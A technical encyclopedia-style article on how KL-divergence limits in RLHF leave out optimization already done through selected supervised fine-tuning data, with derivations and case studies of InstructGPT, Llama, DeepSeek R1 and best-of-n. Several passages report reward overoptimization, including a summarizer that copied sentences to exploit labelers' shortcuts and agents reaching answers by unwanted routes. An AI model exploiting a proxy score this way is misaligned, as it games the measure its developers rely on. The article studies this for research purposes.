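# Uncounted optimization in supervised fine-tuned reference models

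## Reference models and what a KL budget counts

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its output. Developers apply it after other training and usually limit how far it can move the model from its starting point, called the reference model. They usually measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a quantity from information theory. Because the distance is measured from the reference model, it leaves out all earlier training. Often that training already included some optimization, because the developer trained the reference model on outputs chosen for scoring well on the same sort of score that RLHF later maximizes. Discussions of "uncounted optimization" concern how much optimization this selection amounts to and whether it matters.

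### How a reference model comes about

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model until it gives high probability to a very large body of general text. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) points out that this goal poorly matches what users want, since capturing the statistics of text is not the same as doing what somebody asks. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base was given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with governors, gambling legislation and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

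Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the first step towards the second kind of behaviour. It continues maximum-likelihood training, but on prompts paired with responses chosen as good. In this step of training InstructGPT, the OpenAI models that set the pattern for later assistants, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations by hired labelers (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The model learns to imitate good answers without anyone having to state what makes them good.

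The later optimization stage needs a score. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine responses to a prompt, and trained a reward model to predict the rankings with a single number per response. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the SFT model towards responses with high numbers. This score is a proxy for what the developer wants. A rater's grade is also a proxy, as Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues found when they trained a model to summarize (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019). Labelers preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to the human-written ones 96% of the time, but the model was mostly copying whole sentences from the post. The researchers suspected that some labelers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy.

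### Divergence, in nats

Take two probability distributions, p and q, over the possible responses to a prompt. The KL divergence of p from q is the average, over responses drawn from p, of the logarithm of p's probability divided by q's:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

KL divergence calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. For example, if a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, the reference model might give each a probability of 0.5. After further training, the model (called the "policy" in reinforcement learning) gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. The policy's divergence from the reference is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. The reference's divergence from the policy is about 0.51 nats. The common name "KL distance" is therefore imprecise, as Lambert notes, because a true distance would be the same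 in both directions.

If a policy produces only responses from some set, and keeps their relative probabilities the same as in the reference model, its divergence is ln(1/s), where s is the share of the reference model's output that falls in the set. In this case, six nats corresponds to always producing a kind of response that the reference model produces about once in 400 tries, and ten nats to about once in 22,000.

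A published KL figure may be per token or per response. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), implementations commonly spread the KL penalty over the tokens and apply the reward model's score once, at the end. Ziegler and colleagues steered their policies to 10 nats for cheerful story continuations and 6 nats for vividly descriptive ones. Each continuation was 24 tokens long, so these figures equal roughly 0.4 and 0.25 nats per token. At 0.4 nats per token, a 500-token answer would reach 200 nats. The values below are per response unless stated as per token.

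### The objective and its solution

For a prompt x, the later stage looks for the policy π that maximizes expected reward minus a charge for divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here r is the proxy score and β > 0 is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of KL divergence. The same objective applies when the score comes from an automatic correctness check rather than a model of human preferences. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats the source of the reward as the only difference between the two cases.

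The best policy has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The objective can be written in terms of π* as β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is never positive and equals zero only when π equals π*. So the optimum is π*, the reference model with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward over β. *EXACT* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier and shows that the solution is unique.

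In the two-response example, let A score 1 and B score 0, and set β to 0.455. The factor exp(1/0.455) is about 9, so the odds of A go from 1:1 to 9:1, which gives the policy with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. A lower β raises the odds of A further. As β approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring responses among those the reference can produce, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. A response whose probability under the reference is exactly zero stays at zero, however large its reward.

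The thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) develops a Bayesian reading of the formula at length. The reference model is the prior, the exponentiated reward acts as the evidence, and the optimized policy is the posterior.

In practice, training only approximates the optimal policy. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimal policy on a task with a known reward and found that the trained policy still fell significantly short of it after two million sampled continuations, though longer training largely closed the gap. They also found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different KL divergences, and in some experiments they adjusted β during training to reach a target divergence. Lambert and others call the policy's final divergence a KL budget, whether the developer fixes β or the target.

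### What the limit is for

One purpose of the KL penalty is to keep the policy's outputs where the reward model is reliable. A reward model learns from a limited range of text, and its scores on unfamiliar text may mean little. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gave this as a reason for penalizing divergence from the SFT model, along with preventing the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer. The reliability argument favours an SFT model as the reference, provided that the reward model's training examples came from such a model. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their comparisons for InstructGPT from the outputs of supervised models.

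The penalty also helps preserve the model's earlier abilities. In Ziegler and colleagues' story-continuation tasks, labelers judged only style, and the researchers relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic. Lambert reports later experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which the loss of old abilities closely followed the KL divergence between the trained model and its initial version (R² = 0.96), across several kinds of SFT and reinforcement learning. But a penalty measured from the SFT model is not always enough to preserve these abilities. Ouyang and colleagues used one and still saw scores fall on several public language benchmarks. They greatly reduced these declines by mixing updates on pretraining text into the reinforcement learning.

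The KL penalty's most relevant purpose for uncounted optimization is to limit overoptimization, in which further gains on the proxy come with losses on the true objective. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarization policies against one reward model with progressively weaker penalties, and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse even as the predicted preference stayed high. Eventually, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

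Researchers generally plot such results against KL divergence from the initial policy, using it to measure how much optimization has taken place. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) did this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, with a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. A strong enough KL penalty eliminated overoptimization of a single proxy trained on noisy labels, but it significantly reduced final performance. A penalty one-twentieth as strong sufficed when they optimized conservatively against several reward models at once. A KL limit restricts all movement away from the reference, useful or not, and it can only restrict movement that takes place after the reference is in place.

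### The part before the count

Suppose a developer draws ten responses to each prompt from a pretrained model, keeps the one that a reward model scores highest, fine-tunes the model on the kept responses and names the result the reference. The developer can truthfully report a divergence of zero, because every distribution has zero divergence from itself. If reinforcement learning then moves the policy by 10 nats, the reported divergence will be 10 nats. Neither figure counts the earlier selection of fine-tuning data with the reward model, which in Bayesian terms put some of the evidence into the prior. The usual formula for the best of n samples, log n − (n − 1)/n, gives about 1.4 nats for that selection.

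Real pipelines contain steps like these. Lambert writes that the reference is most often the SFT model but can also be a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning. He describes how the makers of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 filtered samples from a model near the end of a reinforcement-learning run, fine-tuned on about 800,000 of them, and then began another round of reinforcement learning.

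Some developers periodically reset the reference to the current policy and continue with the same β, which restarts the KL count. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calculates the exact effect for an ideal optimizer. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, so k rounds give the same result as a single optimization from the first reference with β divided by k. In the two-response example, a second round takes the odds of A from 9:1 to 81:1. The policy has then moved 0.07 nats from the reset reference, but 0.63 nats from the original.

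The hidden movement need not be harmful. In that paper's experiments, the predicted equivalence between resets and a lower β held for the proxy reward, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. The asymptotic argument does not explain this difference, so the paper offers an explanation based on training dynamics.

The amount that went uncounted can mean either the uncounted divergence or the selection component. The uncounted divergence is the whole KL divergence of the reference model from its pretrained model, KL(π_ref‖π_pre). The selection component is only the part of that divergence that comes from choosing outputs by the proxy, as opposed to learning a format, a style or a task.

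The two can differ a great deal. A pretrained model might answer a question directly only once in a thousand tries, and otherwise continue with more questions or stray web text. Training it to answer directly every time, with no preference among the answers, produces a KL divergence of ln 1000, or 6.9 nats, from the pretrained model. If the developer also keeps the best of ten direct answers, and fine-tuning reproduces that choice perfectly, the selection adds 1.4 nats, for a total of 8.3. The two figures add exactly here because the change of format scales up the probability of every direct answer by the same factor. Counting all 8.3 nats as optimization against the proxy would overstate that optimization about sixfold, while counting only from the reference model would miss it entirely. In practice nobody knows the split in advance, but a developer could estimate it by fine-tuning a second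 copy of the pretrained model on one response picked at random from each ten, and comparing the two fine-tuned models.

The whole divergence matters when the concern is lost abilities, because a model can forget things while learning a harmless format. For overoptimization, the selection component matters most, because only selection by the proxy favours responses that exploit the proxy's errors.

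The early papers already show that a reference model can differ from the pretrained model without having been selected for human preference. Before any reinforcement learning on the story tasks, Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned their GPT-2 model on a corpus of books and sharpened its output distribution by lowering the sampling temperature to 0.7. This moved their "initial" model some distance from the pretrained one, but none of that distance came from selection, because neither labelers' preferences nor a reward model had picked the books. InstructGPT's reference model did involve some selection. Ouyang and colleagues trained their SFT models for 16 epochs and chose the final version by its reward-model score on held-out prompts. Choosing among a few versions of a model is presumably much weaker selection than choosing among ten responses to every prompt, but it means the reward model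 influenced the choice of reference before anyone measured a divergence from it.

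## How selection enters supervised training data

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used a proxy score to choose between finished versions of the reference model. More often, such a score, or the people whose judgments it imitates, shapes the model earlier by determining which responses go into the fine-tuning data.

### Four forms of selection

In best-of-n selection, the developer draws n responses to each prompt from a model, scores them with a reward model and keeps only the highest-scoring one. A response only has to beat the n − 1 others drawn with it, so every prompt supplies one training example, even if all the responses to it were poor. Drawing more responses makes the selection stricter.

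Threshold filtering applies a fixed test to each response separately. The test can be a program that compares the final answer with a known one, or a minimum grade from a person or another model. The developer keeps every response that passes, so ten draws may yield ten examples or none. Strictness depends only on the pass rate, so if 5% of responses pass, drawing two thousand instead of twenty gives more data but doesn't make the selection stricter.

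Selection is harder to measure in human demonstrations, because people write the responses instead of choosing among a model's samples. It happens when the developer hires the writers, when the writers aim for what a grader would like, and when the developer discards weak examples. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. The contractors both wrote the demonstrations and ranked the outputs that trained the reward model, so the demonstrations and the reward model probably reflected some of the same preferences and oversights. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) describe heavier discarding in *LLAMA 2*. For Meta's Llama 2 chat models, they set aside millions of examples from third-party datasets, commissioned 27,540 of their own and saw notably better results. A pass rate can't measure this kind of selection, because the pretrained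 model did not write the candidates and might almost never produce some of them.

Checkpoint selection is a choice among whole models. The developer saves several versions during training, or trains several variants, and keeps the one whose outputs score highest on the proxy. The developer makes this choice once for all prompts, and checkpoints from one training run tend to be similar, so there is less variation to select from.

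### Two procedures called "rejection sampling"

Many papers use "rejection sampling" for both best-of-n and threshold filtering. In statistics, rejection sampling means sampling from a target distribution p by drawing y from another distribution q and accepting it with probability p(y)/(M q(y)), where M is a constant large enough to keep that ratio from exceeding one. The accepted draws follow p exactly. Threshold filtering is a special case, in which p is the model's distribution restricted to passing responses and the acceptance probability is either a constant or zero. Best-of-n does not fit the definition, because whether a response is kept depends on the others drawn with it.

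Touvron and colleagues nevertheless use "rejection sampling" for best-of-n, as does *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). *Open Data Synthesis For Deep Research* (2025) uses it for threshold filtering, keeping only the attempts that end in a correct answer. Suppose each response has a 10% chance of passing a test. Threshold filtering yields a dataset in which every response passes. Best-of-ten with the same pass-or-fail score yields a passing response for only about 65% of prompts and keeps a failure for the rest. So readers can't tell how strong the selection was if a report mentions only rejection sampling with ten samples per prompt.

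### Prompts that drop out

Threshold filtering also changes the mix of prompts. Suppose half of the prompts in a dataset are easy, with a pass rate of 90%, and half are hard, with a pass rate of 5%. If the developer draws ten responses to each, an easy prompt supplies nine training examples on average and a hard one supplies 0.5. About 60% of the hard prompts supply none. Hard prompts make up half of the dataset but supply only about 5% of the training examples.

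A KL divergence calculated prompt by prompt cannot measure this change, because it compares distributions over responses to a given prompt. The effect appears only indirectly, in how well the model learns to answer each kind of prompt. Developers can restore some balance by capping the number of examples per prompt, but a cap does not help prompts with no passing responses.

*KBQA-R1* (2025) is an extreme case, in which a model answers questions by querying Freebase, a large database of facts, through structured actions. Very few of the untrained model's attempts passed, since most contained invented relations or malformed queries, and raising the sampling temperature or the number of attempts brought diminishing returns. *KBQA-R1* therefore showed the model a reference sequence of actions while it generated its reasoning. This keeps prompts that filtering would otherwise remove, but the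 samples no longer come from the model's ordinary distribution. A response the model often gives after seeing the solution may be extremely rare without it. Fine-tuning the model to produce such responses without the hint can therefore change it much more than one would expect from the pass rate.

### Why imitating selected responses optimizes the score

During supervised fine-tuning, the training algorithm only raises the probability of the responses in the dataset and never receives a score. The score influences training because it affects which responses are included in the dataset.

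Take a model π₀ that produces the samples, and a test R(y) that equals 1 if response y passes and 0 if it fails. Call the pass rate c. The kept responses follow the distribution

$$p_+(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,R(y)}{c}$$

Maximum likelihood training selects the model π that gives these responses the highest average log-probability. That average equals −H(p₊) − KL(p₊‖π), where H(p₊) is the entropy of the kept responses and does not depend on π, so the best possible fit is p₊ itself. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the fine-tuned model always passes a test that the source passed 10% of the time. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) gives the corresponding result for graded rewards, where the model learns to match the source distribution with each response reweighted by its reward.

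If passing earns a reward of 1, the KL-regularized optimum from the previous section also approaches p₊ as β shrinks towards zero. Perfect fine-tuning on filtered samples therefore produces the same distribution that ideal reinforcement learning from π₀ approaches as the KL penalty shrinks towards zero.

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, start from the reinforcement-learning side. Their argument concerns the expected reward J(π), which for a pass-or-fail test is the new model's pass rate. They call the source of the samples the reference policy, but it corresponds to π₀ here, the model before fine-tuning. Because the only available samples come from π₀, they rewrite the expected reward as an average over those samples:

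$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\,R(y)\right]$$

This step requires that π give no probability to responses that π₀ could never produce. They then use the inequality x ≥ 1 + log x, which holds for every positive x and is an equality only at x = 1. Applied to the density ratio, it gives

$$J(\pi)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\!\left[R(y)\left(1+\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right)\right]=c\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_+}[\log\pi(y)]+\text{constant}$$

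The constant contains the terms that do not involve π. The remaining term is the ordinary SFT objective multiplied by the pass rate, so increasing the likelihood of the filtered data raises a lower bound on the expected reward. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) repeats the proof for tasks in which only one exact answer earns a reward.

The bound is exact at the start of training, when π equals π₀, but Qin and Springenberg stress that it loosens as the model moves away from π₀. With a pass rate of 10%, the bound and the true expected reward both start at 0.1. After a perfect fit, the true expected reward is 1, but the bound is only 0.1 × (1 + ln 10), or about 0.33. In this example the same model maximizes both, but that is not always the case.

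Qin and Springenberg illustrate the problem with a choice between two levers. The left lever succeeds half the time and the right one always succeeds. A source policy that picks at random succeeds 75% of the time, and its successes contain twice as many right pulls as left. Fine-tuning on these successes gives a policy that pulls right two thirds of the time and succeeds 5/6 of the time, whereas the best policy would always pull right. Filtering discarded the failed pulls, which were the evidence against the left lever. A second round of sampling and filtering would raise the odds of pulling right from 2:1 to 4:1, so repetition recovers some of the improvement that a single round misses.

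Qin and Springenberg's own remedy gives more weight to kept examples that are more probable under a recent copy of the model than under the source. In the lever problem, it finds the best policy. They also tried it on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model, with 1,000 reasoning examples that other researchers had filtered from about 59,000 candidates. The model scored 66.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, against 56.7% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples, a difference of three problems out of thirty. The experiment also shows how hard it is to count selection from outside, because Qin and Springenberg lacked the weights of Gemini Flash, which they name as the source of the examples, and had to use the starting model's probabilities instead.

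Formal connections between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning establish little on their own. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) rewrites the gradient for any single demonstration as a reinforcement-learning gradient, with a reward of 1 for reproducing the demonstration exactly, 0 for anything else, and a weight of one over the demonstration's current probability. By the same algebra, even pretraining would count as reinforcement learning, with the training text as its goal. Fine-tuning optimizes the proxy because of the filter. If every sample passes, then c = 1, the kept responses follow π₀, and the best fit is the model that produced them, so there is nothing to gain and no proxy has influenced the result.

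Real fine-tuning does not reach the ideal fit exactly, and it usually has no KL penalty to limit how far the model diverges. *Agent Q* (2024) observes that only the number of training rounds limits this divergence in this kind of method. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* says that training without negative examples keeps the model close to the distribution that produced the data, so progress stalls until the developer draws new samples. But on a small dataset, long training can overshoot the filtered distribution, because the likelihood keeps rising as the model memorizes the training responses.

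### InstructGPT and the Llama models

InstructGPT's supervised stage trained well past the usual stopping point. The model began to overfit after one epoch, meaning that its loss on held-out demonstrations started to rise. Ouyang and colleagues continued for 16 epochs because further training improved both the reward-model score and human preference ratings. The reward model therefore also influenced how far the reference model moved from GPT-3. Because human ratings rose too, at least part of the gain in reward-model score was probably real.

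They also gave the baselines a similar advantage. They used the reward model to choose the checkpoints of GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN and T0, two collections of public language tasks, and to choose the introductory text for the prompted version of GPT-3. Two of the researchers each spent an hour writing candidates for this text, and the team used the candidate whose outputs scored highest on the reward model.

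Llama 2 had much more selection before its first reinforcement-learning run. After the supervised stage, Touvron and colleagues trained five successive chat models, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Until V4 they used only best-of-n fine-tuning, despite the "RLHF" in the names. For every prompt, they sampled several answers from the most recent 70-billion-parameter model, kept the one that their best current reward model scored highest, and fine-tuned on the results. They also fine-tuned the smaller models on these answers. They later added proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, running it on the best-of-n checkpoint before sampling again.

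Up to V3, each version learned only from answers sampled from its predecessor, and this repeated selection left V3 worse than earlier versions at composing rhyming lines. The researchers then added the best answers from all previous versions to the data. They report that this fixed the problem but give no figures. A remark about sampling temperature suggests that each new version started again from the base model. If so, the effects of earlier selection passed between versions through the sampled answers, not the weights.

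The PPO stage penalized divergence from what the paper calls the "original policy", with a coefficient of 0.01 for the smaller models and 0.005 for the larger ones. The paper does not specify which model the original policy was. The same passage describes the policy to optimize as the pretrained language model, but an earlier passage says PPO started from the best-of-n checkpoint. A penalty measured from that checkpoint, unlike one measured from the pretrained model, would have left out several rounds of selection by reward models very similar to the one PPO then maximized.

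Touvron and colleagues also compared candidate models at each iteration by their reward scores, and used human evaluations to confirm only the major versions. They knew this risked favouring models that exploited the reward model, so they checked the results against a second reward model trained on a range of public preference data. They saw no divergence between the two and suggested that the repeated updates might be helping to prevent it. The check is somewhat reassuring, but it would miss any error that both reward models shared.

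Llama 3 kept the best-of-n step. For each prompt, the developers typically drew between 10 and 30 responses and used a reward model to choose one. The responses usually came from the best checkpoint of the previous round of post-training, or from the best checkpoint for a particular skill, so the choice of checkpoint also affected which responses were available. Each round therefore started from a model that earlier selection had already shaped, and its n does not measure how far the result was from the pretrained model. In later rounds, the developers also added system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before the conversation, to steer the responses towards a desired tone, style or format. Like the hints in *KBQA-R1*, these instructions changed the distribution of responses from which the reward model chose.

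### Reasoning models

Threshold filtering is common for reasoning models because developers can often check answers automatically. DeepSeek trained the best-known example, R1, in two supervised stages and two reinforcement-learning stages. The first supervised stage used long worked solutions, including some by R1-Zero, an earlier DeepSeek model trained by reinforcement learning without a supervised stage. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), DeepSeek filtered R1-Zero's solutions carefully and had people correct them. DeepSeek mentioned "thousands" of examples without giving the exact composition, but Lambert puts the number above 100,000.

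Reinforcement learning came next, followed by the second supervised stage, which used the roughly 800,000 examples already mentioned. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports that about 600,000 of these were correct reasoning responses from the model that reinforcement learning had produced. The rest covered other tasks and came from either the fine-tuning data or the outputs of the older DeepSeek-V3.

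*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) adds that both supervised stages started from the same pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. No reinforcement-learning algorithm had therefore updated the weights of the model from the second stage. But it had learned to imitate another model near the end of a long reinforcement-learning run, using only that model's correct answers. Calling it a supervised model is accurate but gives a poor idea of how much optimization went into it. Lambert notes that Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models followed a similar recipe.

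The same paper describes a related experiment in which the reference model changed during training. DeepSeek applied its R1-Zero method to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a KL coefficient of 0.001, and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. The uncounted optimization therefore included earlier portions of the same reinforcement-learning run as well as whatever came before it.

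*Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI agents that search for information and compile it into answers, describes supervised fine-tuning as the usual "cold start" before reinforcement learning. The data come either from a stronger model's correct solutions or from repeated rounds of the model's own output. *Open Data Synthesis For Deep Research* used both sources to train its agent, InfoSeeker. The researchers collected attempts by the larger Qwen2.5-72B and by a preview version of InfoSeeker, and kept those that reached the correct final answer. They then used a third model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check the searching and reasoning for shortcuts. This check was sensible because an attempt can reach the right answer by a route the developer would not want the agent to learn, and without the check, fine-tuning would have reinforced such routes before reinforcement learning began.

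### FeedME and the dispute over narrow outputs

Supervised training on selected samples can change a model so much that experienced users mistake the result for reinforcement learning. Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (November 2022), a post by the pseudonymous researcher janus, described strange behaviour in OpenAI's text-davinci-002. Its original title ended with "due to RLHF". Mode collapse, a term borrowed from work on image generators, here means that a model repeatedly gives nearly the same output when many would be reasonable.

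When asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 replied almost every time that there was no single answer, often with more than 99% probability on each token. The pretrained model davinci gave widely varying replies. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with 42 slightly more likely, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. *Mysteries of mode collapse* reports that raising the sampling temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and that at 1.9 the text turned to nonsense before the model moved away from its usual answer, so a low temperature does not fully explain the narrowing. When janus rewrote part of a reply and let the model continue, it often returned to the same ending. Some prompts avoided the problem, such as one that had the model imitate a Python interpreter.

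After months of discussing these behaviours with others as effects of RLHF, janus learned from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002, and added a correction. The mistake was easy to make because OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT centred on reinforcement learning, and OpenAI used the same name for models in its public service. It mentioned only in a side note on its blog that the public models came from a "similar but slightly different" method. A reply to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, the post that announced the correction, linked to a fuller description that OpenAI had just released. The method, called FeedME, was supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that were kept only if labelers rated them 7 out of 7 for overall quality. OpenAI did use RLHF for the next model, text-davinci-003.

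The correction did not rule out RLHF as a cause of mode collapse. The original post also cited the heavily optimized summarization policy of Stiennon and colleagues, which wrote nearly every summary to one template, with recurring misspellings. A later post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in the RLHF model, and some cases in which RLHF models gave more varied outputs than pretrained ones. Other forum users had the opposite impression, that text-davinci-003 gave less varied outputs than text-davinci-002. The models differed in more than their training method, so none of these comparisons isolates a cause.

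Selection by rating can plausibly explain some of the narrowing. If a model thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true, a labeler may prefer that it always answer "probably" rather than "yes" 80% of the time and "no" otherwise. Keeping only top-rated replies would then reduce variety on purpose, and the stock answer about bugs looks like the same effect taken too far. The random numbers are harder to explain this way. A labeler has little reason to rate 97 above 58, and if all valid numbers receive the same grade, filtering leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. The preference for 97 more likely came from another part of the process, perhaps long training on a few examples. If so, it is part of the model's uncounted divergence but not of the selection component.

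## The KL divergence of best-of-n

Researchers measure the strength of best-of-n selection in nats more often than they do for any other kind of selection, because the usual formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, requires only the number of draws, not the probability of any response. The formula is exact in an idealized case and an upper bound in real ones.

### Deriving the formula

Let π₀ be the model that produces the draws, and suppose that scores vary continuously, so ties never occur. A response's quantile u is the share of π₀'s output that scores no higher, so a response with u = 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of what the model produces. For a single draw from π₀, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever units the score uses.

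The best of n draws has a quantile of at most u only if all n draws do, which happens with probability uⁿ. The derivative, n uⁿ⁻¹, is the density of the winner's quantile, while the density for a single draw is 1. Selection depends only on the score, so the density ratio of a response y is

$$\frac{\pi^{(n)}(y)}{\pi_0(y)}=n\,u(y)^{n-1}$$

where π⁽ⁿ⁾ is the distribution of the selected response. With n = 10, responses at the very top become ten times as likely and a response at the median becomes about 51 times less likely. Only the top 23% of responses gain probability at all.

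The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over selected responses, log n + (n − 1) E[log u]. Integration by parts gives the average of log u:

$$\int_0^1 n\,u^{n-1}\log u\,du=\Big[u^n\log u\Big]_0^1-\int_0^1 u^{n-1}\,du=-\frac1n$$

Therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{(n)}\,\|\,\pi_0)=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

| n | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 1.40 |
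| 16 | 1.84 |
| 30 | 2.43 |
| 64 | 3.17 |
| 1000 | 5.91 |

The divergence grows slowly with n. Doubling the number of draws from n to 2n adds log 2 − 1/(2n), which is 0.19 nats for the first doubling and approaches 0.69 as n grows. Going from eight draws to a thousand adds only 4.7 nats.

### How the formula came into use

Stiennon and colleagues gave the formula in a footnote to an appendix, without a derivation. They drew up to 2,048 summaries from a supervised model and kept the one that scored highest on a reward model or on ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a human-written summary. Best-of-2,048 is 6.6 nats from the supervised model by this formula. They also compared best-of-n with policies trained by PPO. At the same average reward, people judged the two about equally good, but the PPO policies were farther from the supervised model.

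OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 post by Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao, explained how to use the formula to measure how much optimization has taken place. Best-of-n is roughly equivalent to sampling from the top 1/n of the distribution, which would give a KL divergence of log n. The exact value is slightly lower. According to the post, the formula is exact if the sampled distribution has no point masses, meaning that no single outcome has a positive probability.

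The post also described an efficient way to measure the true objective at each n. A researcher draws N responses once, ranks them by the proxy and considers every possible group of n. The response ranked k-th from the bottom wins in this fraction of the groups:

$$\binom{k-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{N}{n}$$

Weighting each response's true score by this fraction gives an estimate of the true score under best-of-n. The same N responses work for every n up to N, so one set of samples gives a curve of true score against KL divergence in nats.

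In OpenAI's work on tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached a KL divergence of about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 draws to reach the same divergence. But OpenAI warned that nats from the two methods are not equivalent, because best-of-n gains more per nat when the divergence is small.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) later used this scale in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning when both optimized an imperfect reward model. Coste and colleagues also used only n to calculate the divergence of best-of-n. However, no language model strictly meets the condition in OpenAI's post, because a model's responses are strings of tokens from a finite vocabulary, and each response it can produce has a positive probability.

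### Why the formula is only an upper bound

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025; first circulated in 2024) proved that the true divergence can be smaller than the formula's value but never larger. To see why, we can arrange the possible responses from lowest to highest score along a line of length one, giving each a stretch as wide as its probability under π₀. If a response's stretch runs from a to b, best-of-n returns that response with probability bⁿ − aⁿ, which is the probability that all n draws land at or below b minus the probability that they all land below a.

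In the continuous case, the density ratio n uⁿ⁻¹ would rise steadily as u goes from a to b. A single response covering that interval has only one ratio, (bⁿ − aⁿ)/(b − a), which is the average of n uⁿ⁻¹ over the interval. KL divergence is convex in the density ratio, so replacing a varying ratio with its average can only reduce the divergence, and the reduction is larger when the intervals are wider.

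Beirami and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has two equally likely outputs, scored 0 and 1. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all n draws produce it, which happens with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The divergence is therefore log 2 minus the entropy of a choice with probabilities 2⁻ⁿ and 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. For n = 2, the divergence is 0.13 nats, while the formula gives 0.19. For n = 8, it is 0.67 nats, while the formula gives 1.20. The true value never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, because always returning the better output only doubles its probability. At n = 1000, the formula overstates the divergence more than eightfold.

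The same limit applies more generally. Let ε be the total probability under π₀ of the responses with the highest score. Best-of-n can multiply the probability of these responses by at most 1/ε, and it multiplies every other response's by less, so the divergence cannot exceed log(1/ε). The formula is therefore far too high when scores have few levels. In the earlier example of best-of-ten with a pass-or-fail test and a 10% pass rate, the selected response passes about 65% of the time. The divergence is 0.89 nats, while the formula gives 1.40.

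For long, open-ended responses, the formula is much more accurate. Beirami and colleagues show that it overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely response. For best-of-ten this is 180δ, so the error stays below 0.01 nats if no response has a probability above about 1 in 18,000. A sharper version of the bound replaces δ with the probability that two independent draws are identical. This makes the bound four times the expected number of matching pairs among the n draws, so a developer who almost never sees the same response twice can trust the formula.

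For other cases, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that uses the winning response's probability under π₀. It treats the winner as the highest-scoring response possible and everything below it as continuous. The estimate is close to the usual formula when n times the winner's probability is far below one, and close to the logarithm of one over that probability when the product is far above one. Averaging over several winners gives an estimate for the prompt. They conjecture that this average never falls below the true divergence. Tens of thousands of random numerical trials support the conjecture, but they have no proof. Single estimates can vary widely when some winners are common and others rare.

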